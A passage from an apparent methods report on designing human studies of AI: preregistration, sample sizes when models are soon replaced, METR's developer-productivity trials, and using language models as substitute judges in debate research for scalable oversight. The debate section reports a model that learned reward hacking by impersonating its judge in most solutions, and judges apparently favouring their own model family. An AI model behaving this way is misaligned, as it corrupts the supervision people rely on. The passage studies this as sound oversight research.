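A team can also submit its plan to a journal as a Registered Report, and may include preliminary data from pilots (Chambers and Tzavella, 2021). The journal's promise to publish holds only if the team then follows the plan and interprets the evidence fairly. Reviewers can catch a flaw in the plan before the team pays hundreds of participants.

Innovations for Poverty Action, a research nonprofit, advises submitting a plan at least three months before collecting the main data, and ideally six months to a year. Waiting a year would use up most of the life of a model snapshot that lasts sixteen months. A rule for choosing a replacement model helps because reviewers can approve it before anyone knows which model it will select.

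Machine-learning researchers have tried a faster version. In *The pre-registration experiment*, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) invited papers without results for a workshop at the NeurIPS conference. Reviewers would judge the papers on their arguments and experimental design. The organizers hoped that more negative results would be published, so that other groups would not waste time repeating them. They held another workshop in 2021. According to its website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, authors submitted proposals by September 19 and got decisions on October 22, with results due the following spring.

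PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists 23 full papers from the 2020 workshop. The 2021 website lists ten accepted proposals, but dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual* (2021) lists only three full papers. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues called the 2020 pilot successful in *The pre-registration workshop*. The workshops show that reviewers can assess a plan in about five weeks, but they give less reason to expect that authors will finish the work. The other seven teams may have published elsewhere, run out of time or lost interest after a negative result. The last of these would defeat the purpose of preregistration. Judging by their titles, the papers were about software, so their authors had no participants to recruit.

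### Does preregistration suit a fast field?

Van Miltenburg and colleagues found only four papers that mentioned preregistration in the main archive of research on language processing. They argue that preregistration adds little work because an ethics application already requires a similar description. This may be optimistic, since *Reproducibility* (2025) cites research in which scientists recommended preregistration overall but said that it could lengthen projects and add stress. Van Miltenburg and colleagues also suggest registering only the human evaluation of a system's output. This would suit a lab because its engineers could keep working as usual until the evaluation began.

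Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use their two forms while building a model to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several students needed reminders to commit to one plan. One came to prefer a different way of filling in missing answers but kept to the registered method. When the researchers asked what they would do about a disappointing test score, three students described changing the model and using the test data again, which would make the final score too optimistic unless they reported the reuse. Two students thought they should be able to keep updating the registration. Five of the six saw clear value in the procedure, but a trial this small, with no comparison group, cannot show that the procedure makes results more accurate. The trial does suggest that a lab registering its first study should work with someone who has done it before.

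Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, are more doubtful. They worry that researchers would choose safe hypotheses and miss unexpected discoveries. They also point out that NLP researchers often reuse existing datasets, so there is no obvious moment to register, whereas a clinical trial can be registered just before the first patient joins. Søgaard and colleagues argue that a false result does limited damage because others can quickly rerun most software experiments. They would therefore require preregistration only for confirmatory work in areas where society can tolerate little risk, such as medical or legal systems, and would let researchers relabel a study as exploratory if it took an unexpected turn.

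These are good reasons not to register every pilot, but they support registering the final study of human judges. That study has a clear starting point and is expensive to repeat, and a company might rely on it when deciding how to supervise a powerful model. The pilots still give researchers plenty of chances to find something unexpected.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues cite another objection, from Szollosi and colleagues, that preregistration does not improve theories. A team can register a well-designed test of a badly conceived debate format. OpenAI's informal debates in 2020 exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments without any registered test, and a registered comparison of average accuracy could easily have missed it.

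### Description or hypothesis tests

Some researchers think early studies should not test hypotheses. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten volunteers a practical task lasting several days. All ten could use the internet, and five, assigned at random, could also use an AI model. From this pilot they concluded that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies," because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcomes are too hard to measure.

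They recommend detailed description instead. Researchers should divide the task into stages that participants can attempt even after failing an earlier one, and record the number and type of mistakes at each stage. Several observers should independently write down what participants do, without guessing what the participants think.

Describing what happened, without a statistical test, makes sense for a study of ten people. If four of five succeeded in one group and one of five in the other, a standard exact test would give a p-value of about 0.21, which is very little evidence either way. Larger studies can still use tests even though people differ, because random assignment prevents those differences from systematically favoring one group, and recruiting more people reduces the noise they add. Description also leaves room for selective reporting, since an observer with hundreds of notes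 can pick the most striking ones. A team can reduce this risk by preregistering what the observers will record and how it will sort their notes.

The May 2026 guidelines are much stricter about causal claims. They recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, on the grounds that early false positives in a young field can set bad precedents. Less strict thresholds may be enough for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people in each group. Researchers should also, under the guidelines, report the size of the effect and its uncertainty, and describe evidence as "suggestive," "strong" or "very strong" instead of just significant or not.

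At a threshold of 0.005, the chance of a false success among ten useless debate formats falls from 40% to about 5%. The benefit is largest when few ideas work. Suppose 10 of 100 formats really help judges, and a team has an 80% chance of detecting each of them. At a threshold of 0.05, the team will find about 8 real effects and 4.5 false ones, so more than a third of its discoveries will be wrong. At 0.005, it will find only about 0.5 false ones, but keeping the 80% chance of detecting real effects takes roughly 70% more participants. A study with five people in each group could never meet the stricter threshold, because even if everyone succeeded in one group and nobody in the other, the p-value would be about 0.008.

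The guidelines acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research, and that some teams will find them demanding. They also allow more descriptive work than the threshold suggests, since they call for pilots, interviews and records of how people use the AI.

Description is enough for deciding what to do next, such as which instructions to rewrite, where to add a safeguard, or whether a larger study is feasible. A wrong guess does little harm because the team will soon try again. A public claim that debate makes people better judges calls for the stricter threshold, especially if companies or regulators will rely on it. Romero-Severson and colleagues defend their approach partly on the grounds that uplift studies do not currently settle go/no-go decisions. But Paskov and colleagues report that policymakers and other decision-makers increasingly use such studies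 for important decisions about deployment and governance.

A strict significance threshold can be misused when deciding whether a model is safe to release. Suppose a study finds that a model helps people do something harmful, with a p-value of 0.02. A company could release the model because the result doesn't meet a threshold of 0.005, even though the evidence leans toward a real risk. The company should instead decide before the study begins how large an effect it would accept, then compare that limit with the largest effect still consistent with the data.

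## Choosing a sample size when models are soon replaced

A team has to say in its preregistration how many people it will recruit. The standard sample-size calculation doesn't account for the time available, but a team studying AI may have a limited number of weeks before the company withdraws the model.

### From people to weeks

Suppose a team randomly assigns people to two groups of n and compares their average scores. Let d be the true difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. The difference the team observes will vary around d by chance, with a standard error of √(2/n). A 5% test counts the result as significant if the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To get such a result 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.8 in all. Setting d = 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

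n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

Each group needs 64 people if the standardized effect size, d, is 0.5 and 400 if it is 0.2. The number needed is proportional to 1/d², so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

Recruitment time depends on who the participants are. The table uses illustrative rates of 200 crowdworkers or five scarce experts, such as virologists, per week.

| True effect (d) | People in each group | People in all | Crowdworkers, 200 a week | Experts, 5 a week |
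|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 | 50 | Two days | 10 weeks |
| 0.5 | 64 | 128 | Under a week | 26 weeks |
| 0.3 | 178 | 356 | 2 weeks | 71 weeks |
| 0.2 | 400 | 800 | 4 weeks | 160 weeks |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 16 weeks | 640 weeks |

A team studying a model snapshot that lasts sixteen months has about 70 weeks. Recruiting enough experts to detect an effect of 0.3 would take all that time, leaving none for ethics review or analysis.

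A team with a fixed deadline can solve the formula for effect size. If it recruits r people a week for w weeks, the smallest effect it can reliably detect is √(32/(rw)). Doubling the recruiting time lowers this limit by only 29%.

Meanwhile, the result is going out of date. Suppose people want to know the effect of whichever model is newest when recruitment ends, and that each week this effect moves another 0.01 standard deviations away from that of the model in the study (also an invented figure). After eight weeks, the team has 40 experts and a standard error of 0.32, while the effect has moved by only 0.08. After 32 weeks, the standard error is down to 0.16, but the effect has moved by 0.32. The sum of the squares of these two errors is smallest after about 16 weeks, when the team has 80 experts, enough to reliably detect only effects above 0.63. With crowdworkers, the same calculation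 gives about five weeks and more than 900 people, so the conflict between precision and staying current is much worse for studies of experts.

The team should base the sample size on the smallest effect that would change a decision, which may be larger than the smallest effect of scientific interest. A lab that would adopt debate only if it raised judges' accuracy from 50% to 70% needs about 90 people in each group, compared with nearly 400 to detect a rise to 60%. A lab that shares Barnes's goal of very high reliability may not need a comparison group. If judges' true accuracy is 95%, about 240 independent verdicts give an 80% chance of showing that it is above 90%.

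### What a typical uplift study can detect

Interviews by Paskov, Wei and colleagues, led by researchers at RAND, give an idea of how large human uplift studies are in practice. To find people who had run such studies, they searched Google Scholar for articles published since January 2023. Of the 106 they found, only 10 were experiments that compared people with and without a language model. They invited people who had written those articles, people behind other studies they knew of, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon, whose documents mentioned uplift studies. They also asked each interviewee to suggest other people to interview.

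The researchers approached 53 people and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. Seven worked at independent research institutions and six at universities. The researchers invited company staff several times, but only one took part, probably because of limits on what employees can disclose. The sample therefore provides little evidence about the size of companies' internal studies.

The 16 studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Only three had more than 1,000. Six of the 16 dealt mainly with biology, where suitable participants are scarce. A practitioner who studied legal work recruited law students because practicing lawyers' time cost too much.

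A study with 110 people split equally between two groups, 55 in each, can reliably detect effects above about √(16/55), or 0.54 standard deviations. That is roughly the difference between a 50% and a 75% success rate. Splitting the same people into more groups would make the study less sensitive, while measuring each person several times could make it more sensitive.

If AI access raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, a study of this size would find a significant effect less than one time in five. When it did, it would report a gain of at least 18 percentage points, nearly twice the true gain, because a smaller difference would not be significant.

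In a misuse study with two groups of 55, even identical average scores would not show that a model is safe, because the 95% interval for the difference would still run from −0.37 to +0.37 standard deviations.

Repeating the study on the next model is also expensive because each uplift study needs new participants, whereas a lab can rerun a benchmark overnight. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that reviewers had asked why the team did not try other models, as if the study were a benchmark.

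### METR's early-2025 trial

A team can get more information from each participant by giving them many tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues did this with 16 programmers in their 2025 METR study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

The developers listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, they predicted how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI on that task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens, reported their times and earned $150 an hour.

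The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%.

Two features of the design let such a small group produce a useful result. Each developer worked under both conditions, so neither condition could look better just because it had faster programmers. The developers' predictions of how long each task would take also helped to separate the effect of AI from the difficulty of the tasks. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could account for roughly 36% of the variation. Adjusting for them gives the same precision with about a third fewer tasks. Because the developers made their predictions before the random assignment, using them in the analysis does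 not bias the comparison.

Still, 246 tasks from 16 developers give a less precise estimate than 246 tasks from separate developers would. Tasks by the same developer share that developer's skills and project, and AI may handle some projects much better than others. Suppose AI's effect varies between developers with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. An average over 16 developers then has a standard error of at least 30/√16, or 7.5 points, however many tasks each one completes. With 64 developers, that minimum would fall to 3.75 points.

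The tasks are a reasonable sample for estimating how AI affected these 16 developers' work. For estimating how AI affects experienced developers in general, the sample is the 16 people, whom Becker and colleagues did not choose at random. Their appendix reports several ways of calculating the interval. Allowing for similarities between a developer's tasks made little difference, but repeatedly resampling the developers and then their tasks gave a somewhat wider interval.

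In *Counting the Bandages* (October 2026), the independent researcher Lijo recalculated the interval using the jackknife, which leaves out one developer at a time to see how much the result depends on each. The estimate was still 19%, but the interval now ran from −0.2% to +41.6%, so it just included zero. In Lijo's simulations of 16 workers with 15 tasks each, jackknife intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time, as 95% intervals should, while intervals that treated the tasks as independent contained it only 88% of the time.

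This slightly weakens the claim that AI slowed developers down. Lijo describes it as a sign that the result is sensitive to the method, not as a verdict. An interval that starts at −0.2% differs little from one that starts at 2%, since both allow anything from almost no effect to a severe slowdown.

Lijo's power calculation is more useful for planning. A trial like METR's has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 25%, which is larger than the one METR found. To detect a 10% effect, it would need about 1,350 tasks and a proportional increase in developers, to nearly 90. At two hours a task and $150 an hour, pay alone would rise from about $74,000 to about $405,000.

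Even a much larger trial would cover only one kind of programming. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what other teams might find in similar trials. If effects varied between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics, 95% of results would fall between 55% less time with AI and 193% more. The probability of an average slowdown would be between 66% and 79%. These figures depend heavily on that assumption, which is needed because a single trial cannot show how much trials differ.

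### The late-2025 repeat

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It recruited 10 of the original developers and 47 others, who worked on more than 800 tasks in a wider range of projects.

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
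| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

These estimates from METR (2026) changed from a slowdown to a speedup within a year, but both late-2025 intervals include zero, and the returning developers were only those willing to take part again.

In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain that they did not trust the new estimates, mainly because more developers did not want to work without AI and refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

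Developers who did take part could still keep tasks out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Another submitted tasks but completed none of those randomly assigned to be done without AI.

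A larger sample does not correct this kind of error. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the other six. AI would save two hours out of ten, or 20%. If the developer withholds two of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will measure a saving of one hour out of eight, or 12.5%. A trial of a thousand developers who did the same would also measure 12.5%, with a very narrow confidence interval around that incorrect estimate.

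METR's data provide some evidence that withheld tasks lowered the estimated speedup. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup overall but a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers withheld tasks of this kind, the true speedup was probably larger than the trial found. METR also considers its estimate a likely lower bound.

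Timing the work had also become harder. Some developers did something else while an AI agent worked on a task, so they could not easily say how long the task had taken. Others said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed depending on whether they could use AI. If so, the two conditions did not produce the same work.

AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing code, with each document or piece of code taking an hour. AI then doubles the speed of coding. The engineer's old workload would now take six hours instead of eight, a productivity gain of 33%. But if the engineer still spends four hours on each activity, the day produces four documents and eight pieces of code. That work would have taken twelve hours without AI, so the gain is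 50%. Both figures are correct, and a team has to decide which one it wants to measure before choosing a sample size.

### What METR has tried since

Surveys are quick and don't require persuading people to work without AI. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how badly developers had misjudged the effect in the early-2025 trial. If most people overestimate how much AI helps them, a larger sample will make the survey's estimate more precise but won't correct the bias.

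Amy Deng of METR used 5,305 transcripts from a coding agent to estimate an upper limit on the productivity gains of METR's technical staff. The sample is large, but the transcripts come from one organization's staff and include no comparison with the same work done without AI.

In METR's latest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, which gives an existing model further training. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

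This design avoids several problems of the late-2025 trial. Nobody has to work without AI, and participants can't withhold a task, since the researchers choose it. But METR learns how much better one model is than another, not how much AI helps compared with no AI. The experiment was also a pilot with a single task, so the speedup could be quite different for other kinds of research.

### Designs that save weeks

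METR's early-2025 trial shows the value of measuring people more than once. If each person works once with AI and once without, and their two scores have a correlation of 0.5, a study needs about 32 people to detect an effect size of 0.5, compared with 128 split between two groups. Recruiting experts could then take six or seven weeks instead of six months. The two tasks must be different but similar in difficulty, and researchers should randomize their order because people may get tired or learn from the first one.

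Debate judges who see several formats may carry what they learn from one format into the next. It is safer to assign each judge to one format and have them judge several debates on different questions. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% takes about 800 judges who each give one verdict. If verdicts by the same judge have a correlation of 0.1, about 260 judges who give four verdicts each would be enough. Adding more verdicts per judge soon helps much less, since even with twenty each the team would still need about 116 judges. The team also needs many different debates, because if every judge reads the same five, the study will show little about how people would judge others.

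A standing pool of participants shortens recruitment without changing the number of people a study needs. The team finds suitable people in advance, tests their skills and asks whether it may contact them about future studies. If a pool has 400 experts and 30% accept an invitation, 120 could start within days of a model's release. The results of the earlier tests can also be used to reduce noise in the study's results, as METR's task predictions were.

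A pool of participants becomes less useful over time, however, as people get better at using AI, learn what researchers are looking for, or leave. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that studying the same group six months later would be a very different test because people would be more familiar with language models. A team can add new members for each study and report their results separately, as METR did with its returning and new developers. But if the groups' results differ, the team may not know whether the difference comes from experience or from how people were selected.

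Shorter, more intensive trials are another option, and METR has considered combining them with higher pay. People who would refuse to work without AI for several months may accept a few days, and the company has less time to change the model unannounced. Such trials suit naturally short tasks, such as judging a debate. They are much less suitable for a research project in which a mistake in the first week causes trouble in the tenth. Paskov and colleagues point out that rigorous studies of long tasks can take months or years from design to completion.

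METR also considered assigning each developer to work either with AI or without it for the whole trial. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks. But METR expects this design would lead more developers to refuse to take part, and the trial would lose the statistical power gained by comparing each developer with themselves.

Several practitioners wanted research groups to build shared libraries of tasks so that each team would not have to write and test its own. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a fixed set of about 50 tasks that people would complete with each new model. The tasks would take an average of one hour each, and the estimated cost is around $10,000 per model. If completion times vary about as much as they did in METR's early-2025 trial, two rounds of 50 attempts could reliably detect a new model that makes people about 1.4 times as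 fast as the old one did. Having three people do each task would lower the smallest detectable speedup to about 1.2 times, but would triple the cost. The approach would be good value for tracking large improvements. The library would need regular replacements because developers might train models on tasks that became public.

Pooling the results of many small studies can produce a large sample without a large trial, but the studies must measure similar things. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 studies of programmers' productivity. Some followed people, 3,535 in all, and others followed software projects. Nine measured the time people took, four counted the changes they made to the code, and one counted lines of code. Ten were randomized trials, and the AI tools varied. Averaging such results reduces the error due to chance, but the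 average combines different tools and measures, so a manager cannot easily use it to tell how much time a current model saves.

Teams can avoid much of this by agreeing on the model, tasks and measures before they start. If five teams each recruited five experts a week for a common study, they would reach 128 experts in just over five weeks, while one team would need 26 weeks. They would have to recruit in different places, since teams in the same city would soon be inviting the same virologists.

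## Using language models in place of human participants

Labs can avoid slow recruitment by using language models in place of human participants. A model can judge thousands of debates overnight, and a lab can repeat the study whenever a new model comes out. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) points out that extra responses cost almost nothing. A human study, by contrast, has to stop when the recruitment budget runs out. Ethics review is often not required either, because a model is not a living person, but it may still apply if the team builds its simulated people from interviews with real people.

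Labs use models in two ways, as judges and as simulated respondents. A model judge reads a debate and gives a verdict, which researchers compare with the right answer. A simulated respondent receives a description of a person, such as their age, education and politics, and predicts how that person would answer.

Adding simulated responses gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves, which may not be how people behave. Suppose debate has no effect on human judges' accuracy but raises a model judge's accuracy from about 50% to 52%. With 10,000 simulated judgments in each group, a team has about an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, and with 100,000 it is almost certain to get one, even though the effect does not exist in people.

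### Model judges in studies of debate

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker models in place of human judges, partly to save money and work faster. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged the debates. The study covered nine tasks with 128 questions each and took about five million model calls. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see, as in the earlier studies with people. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, debaters and judges had the same information, so the debaters' only advantage was their greater ability.

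Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped most judges when the article was hidden but made little or no difference on most other tasks. When Kenton and colleagues let the adviser choose which answer to defend, the judges were about equally convinced by right and wrong answers. They noticed wrong choices much more often when the adviser had an opponent. The researchers listed the lack of human judges as a limitation and suggested a comparison with people.

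Later studies examined when debate helps a judge model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Debate helped in three pairs, mostly because judges accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairs the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. A single critique gave most of the benefit. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two sides work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, but two stronger judges did about 3% worse.

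In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a judge's verdicts to train a model on mathematics problems. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge. With a critic, these tricks did not become dominant, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The researchers had to limit the length of the critic's responses because in early trials it won almost every time by writing more.

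If a company plans to use a model judge in training, an experiment with that judge tests the actual supervisor rather than a substitute. The results are much weaker evidence about human supervisors. For example, a person might dismiss a solution that pretends to be the judge but be persuaded by a confident tone that has no effect on the model.

### How well models predict survey experiments

The best evidence for simulated respondents comes from comparing their results with those of experiments that researchers had already run on people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large comparisons. Across 70 preregistered survey experiments, the effects that models predicted correlated at about 0.85 with the effects in people. Across 156 experiments in psychology and management, the correlation was about 0.5, and models reproduced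 the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. In both comparisons, the models' effects tended to be larger than those in people.

A high success rate on real effects means little if the simulation also produces effects that are not there. In the set of 156, up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people were significant in the simulation, depending on the model. Suppose 10 of 100 debate formats really help, and a lab keeps every format that gets a significant result from its simulated judges. At the highest rates, the lab would keep about 8 useful formats and 75 useless ones, so about one in ten would be useful, roughly the same as before the screening.

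Simulated answers also tend to vary too little. Suppose a treatment raises people's scores by 3 points, and their scores have a standard deviation of 10. The standardized effect is 0.3, so a study needs about 180 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the simulation gets the 3 points right but has a standard deviation of only 5, the effect will look like 0.6, and the team will recruit about 45 people in each group. The study will then have around a 30% chance of detecting the real effect.

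Models can predict some groups less accurately than others. For studies of sensitive topics such as race and gender, the share of main effects that models reproduced fell from 77% to 42%. Hullman and colleagues also describe research in which models, asked to answer as members of a group, gave answers that resembled outsiders' ideas of the group more than its members' own answers.

Checking that the simulated answers look realistic may not catch these problems. Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this with three models and an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Realistic answers were only weakly related to accurate treatment effects, and choosing models and prompts for realism could make the estimated effects less accurate.

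The direction of a treatment's effect is easier for language models to predict than its size. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) draws this conclusion from an experiment in which people rated the accuracy of political headlines. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, found much the same in three foreign-policy experiments. They recommend using simulation to find treatments worth testing on people.

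### People and models judging the same debates

The most serious objection to using language models in place of human participants in alignment research is that a simulated human may lack the weaknesses that a study of human judgment is designed to find. Two studies allow a direct test of this objection.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The participants judged claims about the disease after questioning two AI debaters. The researchers then had GPT-4o judge the same claims.

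| Judge | Correct after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o with no description of a person | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o with a participant's background and beliefs | 78.5% |

GPT-4o is a weaker substitute than the first two figures suggest. Its verdicts matched those of the people in only 67.9% of cases, and two judges with these accuracies would match in 58% of cases even if their mistakes were unrelated. The figures imply that when a person was wrong, GPT-4o was also wrong a little less than half the time. A lab that used GPT-4o to study which arguments mislead people would therefore miss more than half of the cases in which people were misled. Describing the participants to GPT-4o made it more accurate than the people it was supposed to imitate.

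Carro and colleagues also tried eight models as judges in the Buenos Aires study, where debate raised people's accuracy by 16 points. Most of the larger models were already about 85% accurate or better before the debate, probably because their training data contained the facts. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, so a lab that relied on Gemma would have concluded that debate makes judges less accurate.

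The researchers tried to make the models more like mistaken people by instructing them to hold a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, whereas debate corrected many more of the people's mistakes than it introduced. The model had made too few mistakes without the instruction, but now it hardly ever recovered from them. The instruction may partly explain this, since the researchers told the model both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its mind if the arguments were good enough.

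Other comparisons suggest that this problem extends beyond debate. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a case in which most members of a simulated crowd were predicted to answer all ten factual questions correctly. For *Judge AI* (2026), researchers gave a model cases that real judges had decided in earlier experiments. The model followed the law more strictly than the judges had, and its decisions were closer to those of students.

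The objection has limits. A model that hasn't been shown an article is ignorant of it in much the same way as a person who hasn't read it, and studies that withhold the article have found that debate helps both. Models can also be useful for comparing procedures. Carro and colleagues found that people judged most accurately with confidence-weighted voting among several judges, followed by ordinary voting and then open discussion. Panels of three Claude judges produced the same order, although the differences among people could be due to chance.

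### Correcting a model with a small human sample

A team does not have to choose between people and models. In prediction-powered inference, it averages a model's predictions over many cases and uses a smaller human sample to correct them:

estimate = average prediction + average difference between people and the model

Suppose a model judges 10,000 debates and is right in 72% of them. People and the model both judge another 200 debates. People are right in 60% of these and the model is right in 70%. The model scores 10 points higher than people, so the team subtracts 10 points from 72% and estimates that people would be right in 62% of the 10,000 debates. This correction works no matter how biased the model is, as long as both sets of debates are random samples from the same source and nobody trained the model on these people's answers.

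A poor model can still make the estimate less precise, because its random errors add to the people's. The remedy is to give the model less weight. Let λ be that weight, r the correlation between the model's predictions and people's results on the same cases, and n the number of human judgments. If both vary equally, with variance σ², and the team has unlimited predictions, the variance of the estimate is:

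σ²(1 + λ² − 2λr) / n

The variance is smallest when λ = r, where it equals σ²(1 − r²)/n. Using human participants alone would give a variance of σ²/n, so adding the model reduces the variance as much as multiplying the number of participants by 1/(1 − r²).

| Correlation | Value of 200 people with full weight on the model | Value with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 143 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 267 |
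| 0.7 | 333 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,053 |

With unlimited model predictions, a correlation of 0.7 between predictions and human judgments multiplies the effective human sample by about 1.96, since 1/(1 − 0.49) = 1.96, while a correlation of 0.3 multiplies it by only 1.10. With ten predictions for each human judgment, the multiplier at 0.7 falls to about 1.80. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that formulas of this kind work well in simulations except with fewer than about 20 human responses.

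The correlation in the formula is between individual predictions and individual results. It is easy to confuse with the 0.85 from the survey comparison, which is a correlation between the average effects of whole experiments and is weak evidence about individual answers. In the debates that Rahman and colleagues studied, the accuracy and agreement figures imply a correlation of only about 0.24. With that correlation, 200 human judgments combined with model predictions would give the same precision as 212 human judgments alone.

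Gains in practice have been modest as well. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. In two social surveys, the gain was no more than 14%. In *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (2025), De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues combined several models' predictions with the results of randomized experiments and needed up to 20% fewer participants for the same precision. Their method relies on the human data alone if the models are useless. Recruiting 20% fewer participants would shorten a 26-week search for experts by about five weeks, but would shorten a study of crowdworkers by only a day or so.

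### Crockett's criticism and a reply

M. J. Crockett (2026), a psychologist at Princeton, objects in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* to handing scientific judgment over to companies' models. Crockett argues that scientists cannot check a model for bias when its maker keeps the training data secret, and cannot reproduce a result when engineers keep changing the model. Crockett also expects models' output to lean toward the views that dominate their training data, and researchers to favor questions that models can answer. Crockett recommends open models with clear documentation, and continued support for methods such as ethnography.

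Crockett had made part of this case earlier with the anthropologist Lisa Messeri, in *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*. A reply to that article, *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, calls their critique "correct but incomplete." It argues that Crockett and Messeri confuse models that replace participants with models that make it easier to study a wider range of people. For example, a model could translate a questionnaire into twenty languages for people to answer.

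The reply is convincing about such tools but does not defend replacing participants. The two sides are also closer than they may seem, since Crockett's own lab uses machine learning to analyze social media posts. Crockett's worry about corporate control is especially relevant to alignment, because a company can supply both the debaters and the judge. In the 2024 DeepMind study, Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would suggest. The researchers suspected the judges preferred arguments from their own model family.

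### When substitution is defensible

| Purpose | Can a model replace people? |
|---|---|
| Finding software faults and unclear instructions | Yes, before a small human pilot |
| Testing a judge that will itself be a model | Yes, since no human judge is involved |
| Choosing which of many designs to try on people | Yes, by comparing the sizes of the predicted effects |
| Estimating how accurate people are | Only with a human sample to correct the model |
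| Finding out what fools or persuades people | No |
| Showing that people can safely supervise a model | No |

Ranking designs by predicted effect avoids the many false positives that come from keeping every design with a statistically significant predicted effect. If predicted and real effects have a correlation of 0.5, the top-ranked of ten designs will on average be about 0.8 standard deviations better than a typical design, compared with about 1.5 for a perfect ranking. The team should also test a few low-ranked designs on people, because otherwise it can't tell whether the model is rejecting good ones.

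Training a model on records of human judgments may make it a better substitute for human participants. Hullman and colleagues describe Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments and tested on new participants and new experiments. But a model trained to debate before human judges may find a way to mislead them that no earlier experiment recorded. A simulated judge would have no examples of that mistake to learn from, so the lab would still have to show the debates to people.

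## Keeping results usable when the model changes

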